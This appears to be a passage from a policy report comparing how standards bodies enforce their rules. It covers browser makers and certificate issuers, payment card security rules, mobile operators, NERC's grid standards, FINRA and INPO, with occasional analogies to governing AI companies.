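In the summer of 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer that had passed its audits, to sign more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 internet addresses, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in in July but did not disclose it. The public found out in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning in Chrome. The main browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

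Symantec was too big to drop that quickly. By Google's count, it had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015. In January 2017 an outside researcher, Andrew Ayer, found suspicious Symantec certificates in public logs. Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who issued certificates in its name, and that at least 30,000 certificates were affected, while Symantec put the number at 127. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's certificates in stages, ending in October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

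In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust that autumn, because the company had repeatedly broken the rules and failed to keep its promises to improve. The case involved no known attack. Certificates Entrust had already issued kept working until they expired. Apple and Mozilla set similar cut-off dates, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, another issuer, in early 2025.

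Browser makers can carry out these threats partly because the evidence is public. Since 2018 Chrome has accepted new certificates only if they appear in logs that anyone can search. Outsiders can check these logs every day, whereas an audit samples an issuer's records once a year. Without the logs, browser makers would have to rely much more on auditors, who missed the problems at DigiNotar.

### The fight over certificate lifetimes

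A certificate can remain valid after the facts it records have changed. If a domain is sold, the previous owner may still hold a valid certificate for it and can use it to impersonate the site. Issuers can revoke certificates, but browsers don't reliably detect this in time. Shorter lifetimes limit the damage, but website owners must then replace certificates more often, and a site whose certificate has expired is effectively offline.

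| In force from | Longest lifetime | Origin of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 60 months | First Baseline Requirements |
| April 2015 | 39 months | Scheduled in the same document |
| March 2018 | 825 days | Forum ballot in 2017 |
| September 2020 | 398 days | Apple's own policy, then Google's, then a Forum ballot |
| March 2026 | 200 days | Forum ballot in 2025 |
| March 2027 | 100 days | Same ballot |
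| March 2029 | 47 days | Same ballot |

A 2017 proposal to limit certificate lifetimes to about one year failed. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives certificates away, was the only issuer to support it. Among browser makers, Google and Mozilla were in favour, Microsoft and Qihoo 360 were against, and Apple abstained, according to the security researcher Helme in *Ballot SC22*.

Google proposed much the same limit again in 2019. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) lists seven browser and software makers in favour and none against, but only 11 issuers in favour, 20 against and two abstaining. To pass, the ballot needed 21 of the 31 issuer votes cast for or against. Bailey (2019) explained Entrust's vote in *Ballot SC22*. Three issuers had surveyed their customers, and 82% of the 3,850 organisations that responded opposed the change. At least 70% of DigiCert and Entrust customers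 had not automated certificate replacement. The 82% is probably too high, because the respondents had chosen to answer and the issuers asking them opposed the ballot or had doubts about it. But many of these customers were still replacing certificates by hand, so the change would have meant extra work for them.

Five months later, in Bratislava, Clint Wilson of Apple told the Forum that the company would impose the limit itself (CA/Browser Forum, *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia*, 2020). Apple's products would reject certificates issued on or after 1 September 2020 if they were valid for more than 398 days. The failed ballot, which 20 issuers voted against, would have applied the limit from April 2020, five months earlier.

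Helme pointed out in *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020* that Apple could enforce the limit alone, even though its browser, Safari, had only about 18% of the market. An issuer could have gone on selling longer certificates for use in other browsers, but hardly any website wants a certificate that fails on iPhones. If three major browsers accept lifetimes of up to 825, 825 and 398 days, a certificate that has to work in all of them can last only 398 days. When each gatekeeper can refuse entry separately, the strictest one sets the standard, whereas the least willing firm set it when the five AI companies had to agree unanimously on a testing period.

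Apple communicated the details of its limit on certificate lifetimes badly. In *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*, Coclin (2020) of DigiCert explained in April that he had drafted a reply to an inquiry for the Forum, saying that Apple would simply reject certificates valid for longer than its limit. Others corrected him, explaining that Apple would treat issuing such a certificate as a policy violation and could stop trusting the issuer altogether. Other members had misunderstood too. In *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (Santoni, 2020), an Italian issuer's representative was still asking Apple in May to publish this rule, and a GlobalSign employee thought it belonged in Apple's official root policy. Issuers therefore knew only from minutes and emails about a penalty that could end their business.

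Google followed in June, when its *Certificate Lifetimes* page set the same limit and the same possible penalty for Chrome. Mozilla waited for a new Forum ballot, SC31, which would write several of the browsers' own rules into the Baseline Requirements. But *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) announced that Mozilla would begin changing its own policy if the ballot failed. Mozilla had already surveyed every issuer in its programme, and all of them intended to comply by September.

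The ballot passed in July with 15 issuers in favour, four against and one abstaining (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC031*, 2020). Seven of the 15 had voted no in 2019. They may have switched without changing their opinion of shorter lifetimes, since a no vote could no longer have kept the longer ones. In *VOTING BEGINS*, Zacharopoulos (2020) voted yes for the Greek issuer HARICA but called the 398-day limit controversial.

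### From 398 days to 47

In 2023 Google suggested cutting the limit to 90 days, either through a Forum ballot or in its own policy, according to Dark Reading's *Google Proposes Reducing TLS Cert Lifespan to 90 Days*. In October 2024 Apple drafted a ballot that would have cut it to 45 days by April 2027, according to heise online's *TLS certificates*.

Zacharopoulos raised the most detailed objections in *Discussion Period Begins*, replying to the formal proposal by Wilson (2025). HARICA would accept certificates lasting 100 days but not 47. He argued that people change their names, yet countries issue passports for five to ten years because replacing them annually would cost a great deal and add little security. He asked how many domains change hands each year, and suggested that issuers watch for those changes instead of making every website renew more often. He expected issuers to handle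 eight times as many certificates, and doubted that the public logs had the capacity. The ballot would also cut how long an issuer may rely on an earlier check of who controls a domain from 398 days to 10, which he thought had no significant security benefit.

Some of these points were strong, especially the question about domain sales, which Wilson's proposal did not answer with a figure. But shorter lifetimes also help when issuers make mistakes. Issuers often fail to revoke faulty certificates on time, and with a short lifetime those certificates expire sooner without anyone's cooperation.

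The final version, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3*, passed in April 2025 with 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted for it. HARICA also voted yes, and Zacharopoulos wrote in the CA/Browser Forum thread *Voting Period Begins* that he hoped members would adjust the timeline if the evidence called for it. Entrust, which had led the opposition in 2019, abstained. By then Chrome had stopped accepting its new certificates.

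Zacharopoulos (2025), the working group's chair, announced in *Results of Review Period* that the ballot had taken effect on 16 May. The first step has since come into force. SSL.com, an issuer, says in its updated *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* that it has issued 198-day certificates since 11 March 2026.

### Does the Forum decide anything?

On the direction of policy, the Forum mostly records what the browser makers would impose anyway. Issuers rejected a one-year limit on certificate lifetimes, and the browser makers imposed it within a year. Before the 2025 vote on shortening lifetimes further, CircleID's *Time to Act as Apple Sets Wheels in Motion* said that Apple or Google would very likely enforce the change even if the ballot failed. That threat works like the regulator's 30-day rule in the earlier example, except that it comes from a company,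 so the 25–0 vote is weak evidence that the issuers agreed. Votes on routine ballots are weak evidence for the same reason. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026), for example, passed 19–0 among issuers and 2–0 among browser makers, although there may have been no objections to that one.

Issuers have had more influence on the timing. The adopted schedule reaches its last step almost two years later than Apple's first draft, and its final limit is two days longer. Issuers can also persuade a browser maker outside the Forum. Google wanted to limit a root certificate's time in Chrome's store to seven years, but settled on 15 after issuers objected and it had studied the data, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together*.

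The browser makers also need the Forum. One reason, given in the 2020 ballot that adopted their rules, is that outside auditors check the Baseline Requirements but do not routinely check each browser's extra rules. Issuers benefit too, because without a common text they must work out the strictest combination of several policies themselves. The Forum's influence is probably greatest when the browser makers disagree or don't care enough to act, as in 2017, when the Forum rejected the one-year limit and no browser maker imposed it.

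### Payment cards

Visa, which voted for the 47-day limit as an issuer in the CA/Browser Forum, is a gatekeeper in its own market. Visa and MasterCard had separate security rules for shops that handle card numbers. In December 2004 the card networks combined these rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and in 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa set up a council to maintain it. Its 12 main requirements include encrypting card data sent over public networks, restricting who can see it and testing security regularly.

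The council writes the standard but leaves the card networks to enforce it through a chain of contracts. A shop that takes cards signs an agreement with a bank, called the acquirer, which has its own agreement with the networks. If a shop breaks the rules, the network charges the acquirer, which recovers the money from the shop. A shop with more than 6 million Visa transactions a year needs an annual on-site assessment, while most smaller shops assess themselves with a questionnaire. Visa began fining acquirers whose large merchants did not comply, and by its own count over three-quarters of the largest American merchants had shown that they complied by the end of 2007.

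Passing an annual assessment is easier than complying all year. Verizon, which sells these assessments, checked organisations between their annual validations and found 55.4% fully compliant in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. It sampled only companies that hired assessors, so small shops probably do worse.

Several companies suffered large breaches soon after passing. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops, passed its assessment in April 2008 and disclosed a breach the following January that eventually turned out to involve about 130 million cards. Target passed in September 2013, and two months later thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers from its tills. Visa's head of risk, Ellen Richey, answered critics in 2009 by saying that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Verizon later reported the same about the card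 breaches it investigated between 2010 and 2016.

The standard probably reduces the risk of a breach, but finding that breached companies were non-compliant cannot show by how much. If 40% of companies complied at any moment and compliance made no difference, the chance that 20 breached companies would all prove non-compliant is about one in 27,000. But investigators look much harder after a breach than an assessor does beforehand, and with hundreds of detailed controls to check, they will usually find a lapse. The networks also have a financial interest in finding one, because they can then charge for it. A fair test would examine similar unbreached companies just as thoroughly.

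The networks rarely use their strongest penalty, which is to shut a company out. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies for a few weeks in 2009, but Heartland kept processing payments and later agreed to pay up to $60 million to Visa's card-issuing banks. Target never stopped taking cards. Shutting out a large shop would lose a network the fees on its sales and annoy cardholders, so networks prefer financial penalties. Merchants sometimes dispute these too. After a breach at the shoe retailer Genesco, Visa collected over $13 million from Genesco's banks, which recovered the money from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that Visa had no right to the money.

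Shops also complained that the standard made them guard a badly designed product. American cards still stored their details on a magnetic stripe that thieves could copy, long after European banks had moved to chips. Shops paid for most of the security rules, while networks and banks would have had to pay much of the cost of changing the cards. From October 2015, the networks made the bank or the shop, whichever had not adopted chips, pay for counterfeit fraud. Visa reported that by March 2019 such fraud had fallen by 87% at shops that had adopted chips. Some thieves moved to online fraud, which chips don't prevent. Still, changing the technology and who paid for its failures seems to have reduced counterfeit fraud more than a decade of security rules did.

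### Mobile phones

Mobile operators can shut out equipment by refusing to buy it or connect it. They order base stations that conform to a particular release of the specifications from 3GPP, the mobile standards body, so a manufacturer that ignores the specifications has almost nobody to sell to. For phones, operators rely on certification. North American operators set up the PTCRB certification scheme in 1997. Operators and manufacturers founded the Global Certification Forum in 1999, as European governments were giving up approval of phone designs. Manufacturers have their phones tested against procedures that 3GPP writes, and for Global Certification Forum certification they also test the phones on live networks.

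Mobile operators have good reasons to insist on certification. A phone that transmits at the wrong power disturbs other customers' calls, and the operator gets the complaints. Manufacturers also gain, because one set of tests gives them access to many networks. The arrangement depends little on threats, and its interface rules would probably spread without certification, though more slowly and with more faulty phones.

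Operators can also apply their power too broadly. When AT&T turned off its 3G network in February 2022, phones needed to be able to make calls over 4G. AT&T had published a list of models that would keep working. The list left out some phones that could technically make such calls, and their owners had to replace them. The specifications for 4G calls left many options open, and AT&T had tested only some models with the options it had chosen. It had little reason to test phones it didn't sell.

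Mobile operators' power to enforce standards is limited too. For most of seventeen years, they could not get Apple to adopt RCS, the successor to text messaging. They could not credibly threaten to refuse to connect iPhones, because an operator that did so would have lost its best customers to a rival. They could insist on the radio specifications because Apple needed its phones to work on their networks and had nothing to gain by departing from those specifications.

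### What a gatekeeper costs

A gatekeeper's rules fit its own needs. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 64 Meeting in Tokyo, Japan* (2025), Google's representatives said Chrome would phase out root certificates that issuers use for other purposes besides websites, such as identifying one company's computers to another's. Google cares about websites, and a root store with a single purpose is simpler to secure. Issuers may still serve their other customers from separate roots, but the burden of moving falls on those customers. Issuers had until June 2026 to adapt, though by February 2026 Google expected the transition to last until the end of 2027.

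The rules also burden website owners, who have no vote. The Baseline Requirements require issuers to revoke certain faulty certificates within 24 hours, even if the customer did nothing wrong. In 2024 a DigiCert customer that could not replace its certificates in time got a court order blocking the revocation. At the Tokyo meeting a lawyer suggested requiring issuers to fight such orders, and members discussed how to teach customers about the contracts they had signed.

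At the same meeting, Trevoli Ponds-White of Amazon complained that a handful of anonymous people on the internet were driving many policy decisions. She meant the people who publicly criticize issuers' mistakes. Ben Wilson of Mozilla answered that he considered whether a comment made sense before asking who had made it, but he also called the problem "the tyranny of the minority". Companies that may lose their business have reason to want to know who is accusing them. But outsiders with no commercial stake have found serious failures, and a rule against anonymous comments would discourage some of them.

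The gatekeeper may also be a competitor. Google runs its own issuer, Google Trust Services, whose staff are listed as attendees in the CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 63 Meeting in Seattle, WA, USA* (2024). The bylaws give Google and its affiliates a single vote, and Chrome's policy applies to Google's issuer too. Symantec and Entrust deserved their treatment because they had failed repeatedly, and their businesses went to DigiCert and Sectigo, not to Google. But Google decides whether a rival issuer survives and would gain some of its customers if it didn't, and the rival has no independent body to appeal to. A cloud company that sold its own AI models while vetting other companies' models would have the same conflict of interest.

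Governments can limit the gatekeeper's discretion, though this brings its own risks. A 2024 European Union law requires browsers to recognise website certificates from issuers that member states have approved. Supporters wanted to reduce European companies' dependence on a few American browser makers. Hundreds of security researchers objected that browsers might have to keep trusting an issuer they had good reason to drop. When an issuer's representative asked how Microsoft would treat these certificates, Microsoft's representative replied that the company would comply with whatever the law turned out to require.

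## Standards enforced by a regulator

Browser makers can punish certificate issuers because they control a product that issuers need, but in some other industries the state does the punishing. An industry body writes the rules, a public regulator approves them, and a firm that breaks them breaks the law. American electricity and stockbroking work this way. The arrangement for American nuclear plants is looser. The industry's own body has no legal powers, but it is backed by a federal regulator that can close a plant. Each of these systems was set up after a disaster, and the one for electricity came only after a second.

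### Electricity

Utilities founded the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, three years after a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. NERC wrote operating rules for the grid, but for almost four decades utilities could ignore them without penalty. Utilities had some reason to comply, since a failure on one network can spread to others. But a utility that skimps on trimming trees under its lines keeps all the savings and bears only part of the risk.

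On 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. A software fault had silenced the alarms at FirstEnergy, the local utility, and its operators did not understand what was happening for more than an hour. The failure spread across eight states and Ontario and left more than 50 million people without power. American and Canadian investigators found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's rules, and their first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory. Congress had been considering bills to do that since about 1999 and passed one in 2005.

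Under the 2005 law, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certifies one independent organisation to write standards for the whole grid, and in 2006 it chose NERC. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular problem, but it cannot write one itself. It must also give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, and no standard may force a utility to build new lines or power stations. Federal law requires utilities to follow the standards, whereas under the European "presumption of conformity" a firm may ignore a standard if it can show in some other way that it meets the law.

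In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had proposed, and ordered changes to 56 of those. All 83 took effect that June. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $1.5 million. NERC and its regional partners propose most penalties, and FERC can review them. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million in 2009 over a 2008 blackout. NERC does not always name violators. When it fined a company $10 million in 2019 for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards, it withheld the name to avoid helping attackers, but reporters soon identified the company as Duke Energy.

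### When the industry votes no

Volunteers, mostly from the industry, draft NERC's standards, and a body of registered voters must approve them. NERC sorts the voters into ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and small customers. It calculates the share of yes votes in each segment, and the average of these shares must reach two-thirds. Suppose only two segments vote, and 40 of 100 transmission owners and all 10 small customers vote yes. The average is 70%, so the standard passes with fewer than half of the individual votes.

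This system should protect customers, but a segment with fewer than ten voters counts for proportionally less. According to NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a paper by a task force on reforming the process, four of the ten segments have never reached their full weight, and the two for electricity users are chronically short of voters. Meanwhile, a utility that owns lines, runs power stations and sells to households can vote in the segment for each of those activities.

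The ballot also gave the industry a veto over its regulator, because just over a third of the vote could block a federal order. FERC's *Order on Compliance Filing* (2011) describes a case in which FERC had ordered three changes to a standard on how utilities rate the capacity of their equipment. A draft with all three won more than two-thirds of the vote, but NERC's rules required another ballot because someone had voted no with written reasons, and the draft lost. NERC started again, and the voters approved a version that left out one of the changes. NERC and others protested that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards. FERC answered that NERC could propose an equally effective alternative, but the voters could not ignore an order.

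The result was Section 321 of NERC's rules, which FERC approved in March 2011. It applies when the usual process fails to produce a standard that FERC has ordered. NERC's board of trustees, whose members are independent of the industry, can then hold a technical conference, revise the draft and put it to another ballot within 45 days, and it may adopt the standard with only 60% approval. The board can also skip the ballot and have a committee or NERC's staff write the standard, then decide whether to adopt it after the public has had 45 days to comment. If the board thinks the standard is bad, it can still send it to FERC and recommend not putting it into effect.

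The board went thirteen years without using Section 321, then used it twice within five months. The first case concerned solar farms, wind farms and batteries, which connect to the grid through electronic inverters. Inverters can switch off during brief disturbances that a conventional generator would stay connected through, so a small fault may suddenly remove a lot of power. FERC had set a deadline of 4 November 2024 for a standard on this, but the draft failed several ballots. In August the board ordered a conference and one more ballot at the lower threshold, as NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time* (2024) reports. FERC approved the standard in July 2025. A year later, a revised version passed an ordinary ballot with 88%, according to *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) from New York's state reliability council (NYSRC), which voted against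 the revision.

The other case began in 2011, when a freeze shut down power stations in Texas and the Southwest. Federal staff recommended winter rules for generators, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another storm cut off power to more than four million Texas homes and businesses, and the state attributed 246 deaths to it. The first mandatory winter standard took effect in 2023. FERC approved a stronger one in June 2024 and gave NERC until 27 March 2025 to fix its remaining flaws. NERC (2025) announced that the revision won only 44.54% in its last ballot, two points more than in the previous one. RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* (2025) reports that the board took over in January 2025, chose a procedure that requires no ballot, and later sent the finished standard to FERC.

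The board has also used its authority as a threat. Before a January ballot on winter rules, its chair, Ken DeFontes, warned that if the ballot failed the board would have "no other choice but to invoke a special rule", Utility Dive reports. As in the example of the five AI companies, a threat like this wins votes only if the standard on the ballot is weaker than the one the regulator would impose. FERC had already specified what the revised winter standard had to fix, so voters could probably have avoided little by agreeing among themselves. They lost nothing by voting no, and it put their objections on record. With this authority, the board got a standard on time but without consensus.

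FERC's deadlines have a mixed record too. The figures in this table come mostly from NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026).

| Subject of the standard | Deadline from FERC | Approval in successive ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting sudden losses of solar and wind power | None | 32%, 91% |
| Physical security of substations | None | 12%, 47%, 57%, 79% |
| Monitoring traffic inside control networks | September 2026 | 84%, 87% |
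| Preparing power stations for winter (revision) | March 2025 | Under 45% in the last two |

FERC asked NERC to review its physical security standard in December 2022, days after gunfire at two North Carolina substations cut power to about 45,000 customers. The new standard still needed two years of ballots. The network-monitoring standard passed its first ballot about six months after the project began, but it only extended an existing standard to more equipment, so it might have passed quickly even without a deadline.

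NERC has moved fastest on data centres. Since 2022 it had been studying their sudden disconnections from the grid, including one in July 2024 when about 1,500 megawatts of demand in northern Virginia dropped off at once. In July 2026 FERC ordered mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The drafts passed their final ballot by mid-October and would cover sites of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage lines (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November. These standards were prompted by near misses rather than a blackout, so the industry doesn't always need a catastrophe before it acts. It helped that many of the voters were utilities and that much of the burden falls on data centres.

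NERC still considers its process too slow. The number of registered voters fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and some experts complain that they can't keep up with the drafts. Since 2023, a new rule, Section 322, has let the board order a standard without waiting for FERC. In February 2026 the board also accepted a plan to overhaul the process, and NERC intends to submit the necessary rule changes for the board's approval in spring 2027. Curry, who works for an industry contractor, writes in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* that a standing group of about 24 members would replace the open ballot, and that some utilities fear rushed standards and less varied advice. A group of 24 would be quicker to persuade, but it would also be easier to capture, because each seat would matter more.

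### Stockbrokers

Some proposals for regulating AI companies take FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, as a model. It also originated in a disaster, the crash of 1929. Congress put securities markets under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, and in 1938 it allowed brokers to form associations that would police their members under the SEC's supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. In 2007 it merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA, which is still a private corporation.

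With few exceptions, a firm that buys and sells securities for the public has to belong to FINRA, which writes rules on how its members treat customers, keep records and advertise. FINRA must file each rule with the SEC, which publishes most of them for comment and then approves or rejects them. Some changes, including many changes to fees, take effect on filing, though the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them, which FERC cannot do with NERC's standards.

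FINRA examines each member at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. It can fine or suspend a firm or broker, order them to repay customers, or expel the firm. Its largest fine so far was $57 million, which the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay in 2021. Robinhood also agreed to pay customers about $12.6 million. A firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

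FINRA takes no tax money. Members pay fees based on their revenue, number of employees and trades. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, which gives it an incentive to impose them, and it tries to limit that incentive by not setting a target for fines in its budget. Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on its board. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, three from small firms, three from large firms and one from a mid-size firm.

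The public majority is partly a response to a scandal. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market that the NASD then ran, hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents a share or more, when 12.5 cents might have been enough, and the difference cost customers money. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police its own dealers. The NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give independent members at least half of the seats on its board. The industry body had protected its members at their customers' expense, and the SEC corrected this only after outsiders had published the evidence.

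The two layers of supervision can also fail together. FINRA found in a 2009 review that it had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford, whose firm sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. It did not act on the warnings properly, partly because staff doubted that the certificates counted as securities. Bernard Madoff, who ran a much larger fraud, had been chairman of Nasdaq, and his brother had sat on the NASD's board. FINRA had authority over his brokerage but not over the advisory business that committed the fraud. The SEC had authority over both and also failed to uncover the fraud, despite receiving six substantial complaints about him.

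### Can a private body shut down a firm?

FINRA has less freedom to expel a firm than a browser maker has to drop a certificate issuer, because the government gives FINRA its power. In 2023 it began an expedited proceeding to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage that, according to FINRA, was defying an earlier order about overcharging customers. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA was either a private body using government power without enough supervision or a part of the government whose officials were not appointed as the Constitution requires.

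The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in November 2024 that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or Alpine's time to request a review had run out. The court relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress to give government power to private bodies without public control, according to the law firm Stradley's summary, *D.C. Circuit Ruling* (2024). Federal law turns FINRA's membership decision into what the court called "a flat legal prohibition on trading securities at all" (quoted in the National Law Review). A firm can recover a fine if it wins on appeal, but an expelled firm has to close its trading business, and a later SEC review could not undo that, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment.

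The ruling was narrow. The judges agreed on the limit to expulsion but split 2–1 on FINRA's broader authority, according to the law firm Sidley (2024). The court did not decide the argument about appointments. It let the expedited proceeding continue and sent the rest of the case back to the lower court. FINRA can therefore still expel members, but only after the SEC has had a chance to review the expulsion.

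The regulator's reserve powers also matter to the courts, as a case from horse racing shows. In 2020, after a series of horse deaths, Congress created a private authority to write safety and anti-doping rules for the sport and let the Federal Trade Commission approve or reject them. In 2022 an appeals court in New Orleans struck the arrangement down because the Commission could not change the rules itself. Congress gave it that power within weeks, and the court later upheld the rule-making part of the law. The SEC can already change FINRA's rules, but FERC cannot change NERC's standards. A utility might one day try the same argument there, though FERC can at least order a new standard.

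### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and about half of its core melted. Little radiation escaped. By the end of the year, the utilities that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that President Carter's panel on the accident had recommended such a body. No law required it, but every nuclear utility joined.

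INPO writes guidelines on how to run a plant well, and every two years or so it sends a team to evaluate each plant. The team usually includes experienced staff from other utilities, who watch the operators at work for about two weeks. INPO rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and reports to the utility's chief executive. It also reviews the plants' results at an annual meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The public does not see the ratings.

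The chief executives have financial reasons to care about each other's plants. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the federal Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute, up to a limit that now exceeds $150 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe more than $1.5 billion for an accident at someone else's plant. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A utility could leave INPO, but Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, thinks it would find insurance nearly impossible to get. Since federal rules require plant owners to carry insurance, INPO membership is close to compulsory.

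The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps the legal powers to license plants, inspect them and shut them down. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, that INPO's influence depended on the threat of these powers. His evidence includes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose management INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter about the company to its directors, and within months its top two executives were gone. Peer pressure worked only after the regulator had made the company's failure public and expensive.

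### Did INPO make plants safer?

American nuclear plants improved after 1979. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they would have produced running constantly at full power, and since the early 2000s they have produced about 90%. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the utilities' own safety culture, a strong regulator, INPO, and the NRC's decision to concentrate on the largest risks. NEI has no reason to play down any of these factors, and it does not separate their effects.

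INPO's effect is hard to isolate. Every plant joined, so there are no outsiders to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the same accident. Utilities also replaced equipment and learned from experience, and owners closed some of the worst plants. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that selling reactors to companies that had to compete in the electricity market, many of which owned several plants, raised output by about 10%. Their result doesn't measure safety, but it shows that output, one of the usual measures of INPO's success, can rise for other reasons. INPO probably helped, since it spread lessons from one plant to the rest and gave chief executives a reason to listen, but nobody can say by how much.

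INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO's evaluators and the NRC's inspectors had overlooked it.

INPO keeps its reports secret because operators are more likely to admit mistakes to colleagues than to newspapers or a regulator that can fine them. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO's ratings are fair or whether a plant acted on them. The NRC can read INPO's reports, and a campaign group sued to obtain some that the NRC held. In 1992 an appeals court ruled against the group, because INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily and might stop if the NRC published them.

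The close relationship between the two bodies could also tempt the regulator to leave work to the industry. GAO, the audit office of Congress, looked into this in 1991 and found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. In some cases, though, the NRC had not warned plants about a safety problem because INPO had already done so. This avoided duplication, but the NRC's notices were public and INPO's were not. The two still work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which the United States explains its nuclear safety record to other governments.

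After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, the presidential commission on the accident studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, insisted that any such body should supplement strong federal regulation. The commission also saw that the model might not transfer, because most nuclear utilities had been local monopolies when they founded INPO and lost little by showing each other their mistakes, whereas oil companies compete for the same fields and guard their methods. It warned against putting a safety body inside the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry, but the oil companies set up their Center for Offshore Safety there in 2011.

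## Which design features go with binding requirements

The commission on the Deepwater Horizon explosion had to guess which parts of INPO would work for oil drilling. Comparing several standards bodies gives a somewhat better basis for such guesses. The table rates ten bodies and projects on six features that might help make requirements binding.

"Market access" means that some party can shut a non-compliant firm out of the market. "Backstop" means that members who block a standard face something they like less than the standard. "No veto" means that no single member can formally stop a standard. "Testable" means that a firm or product can clearly fail the requirements, and "outside checks" means that someone other than the firm looks for failures. "Limits on the regulated" means that the rules keep firms that must follow the standard from controlling the body's votes or money.

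| Body | Market access | Backstop | No veto | Testable | Outside checks | Limits on the regulated | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA/Browser Forum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Issuers comply or lose browsers' trust |
| Payment card council | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Networks enforce it, but many firms lapse between assessments |
| NERC | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mandatory since 2007; the board has had to rescue two standards |
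| FINRA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Binds nearly all brokers; missed the Stanford fraud |
| INPO | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Partly | No | Every nuclear utility joined; effect on safety uncertain |
| 3GPP | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Most mobile networks use its standards |
| IETF | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Its standards run the internet, but take longer than they did |
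| W3C, WebAuthn | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | All the main browsers support it |
| W3C, Do Not Track | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Advertisers' main coalition left; few sites complied |
| IEEE, ultra-wideband | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Deadlocked until members withdrew it |

The card council needs no backstop because shops have no vote with which to block its rules.

The bodies whose rules carry penalties all have a gatekeeper or a public regulator behind them, but that is close to true by definition. It is more useful to compare bodies that had a particular design feature and still ran into trouble, or lacked it and did well.

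### Penalties and backstops

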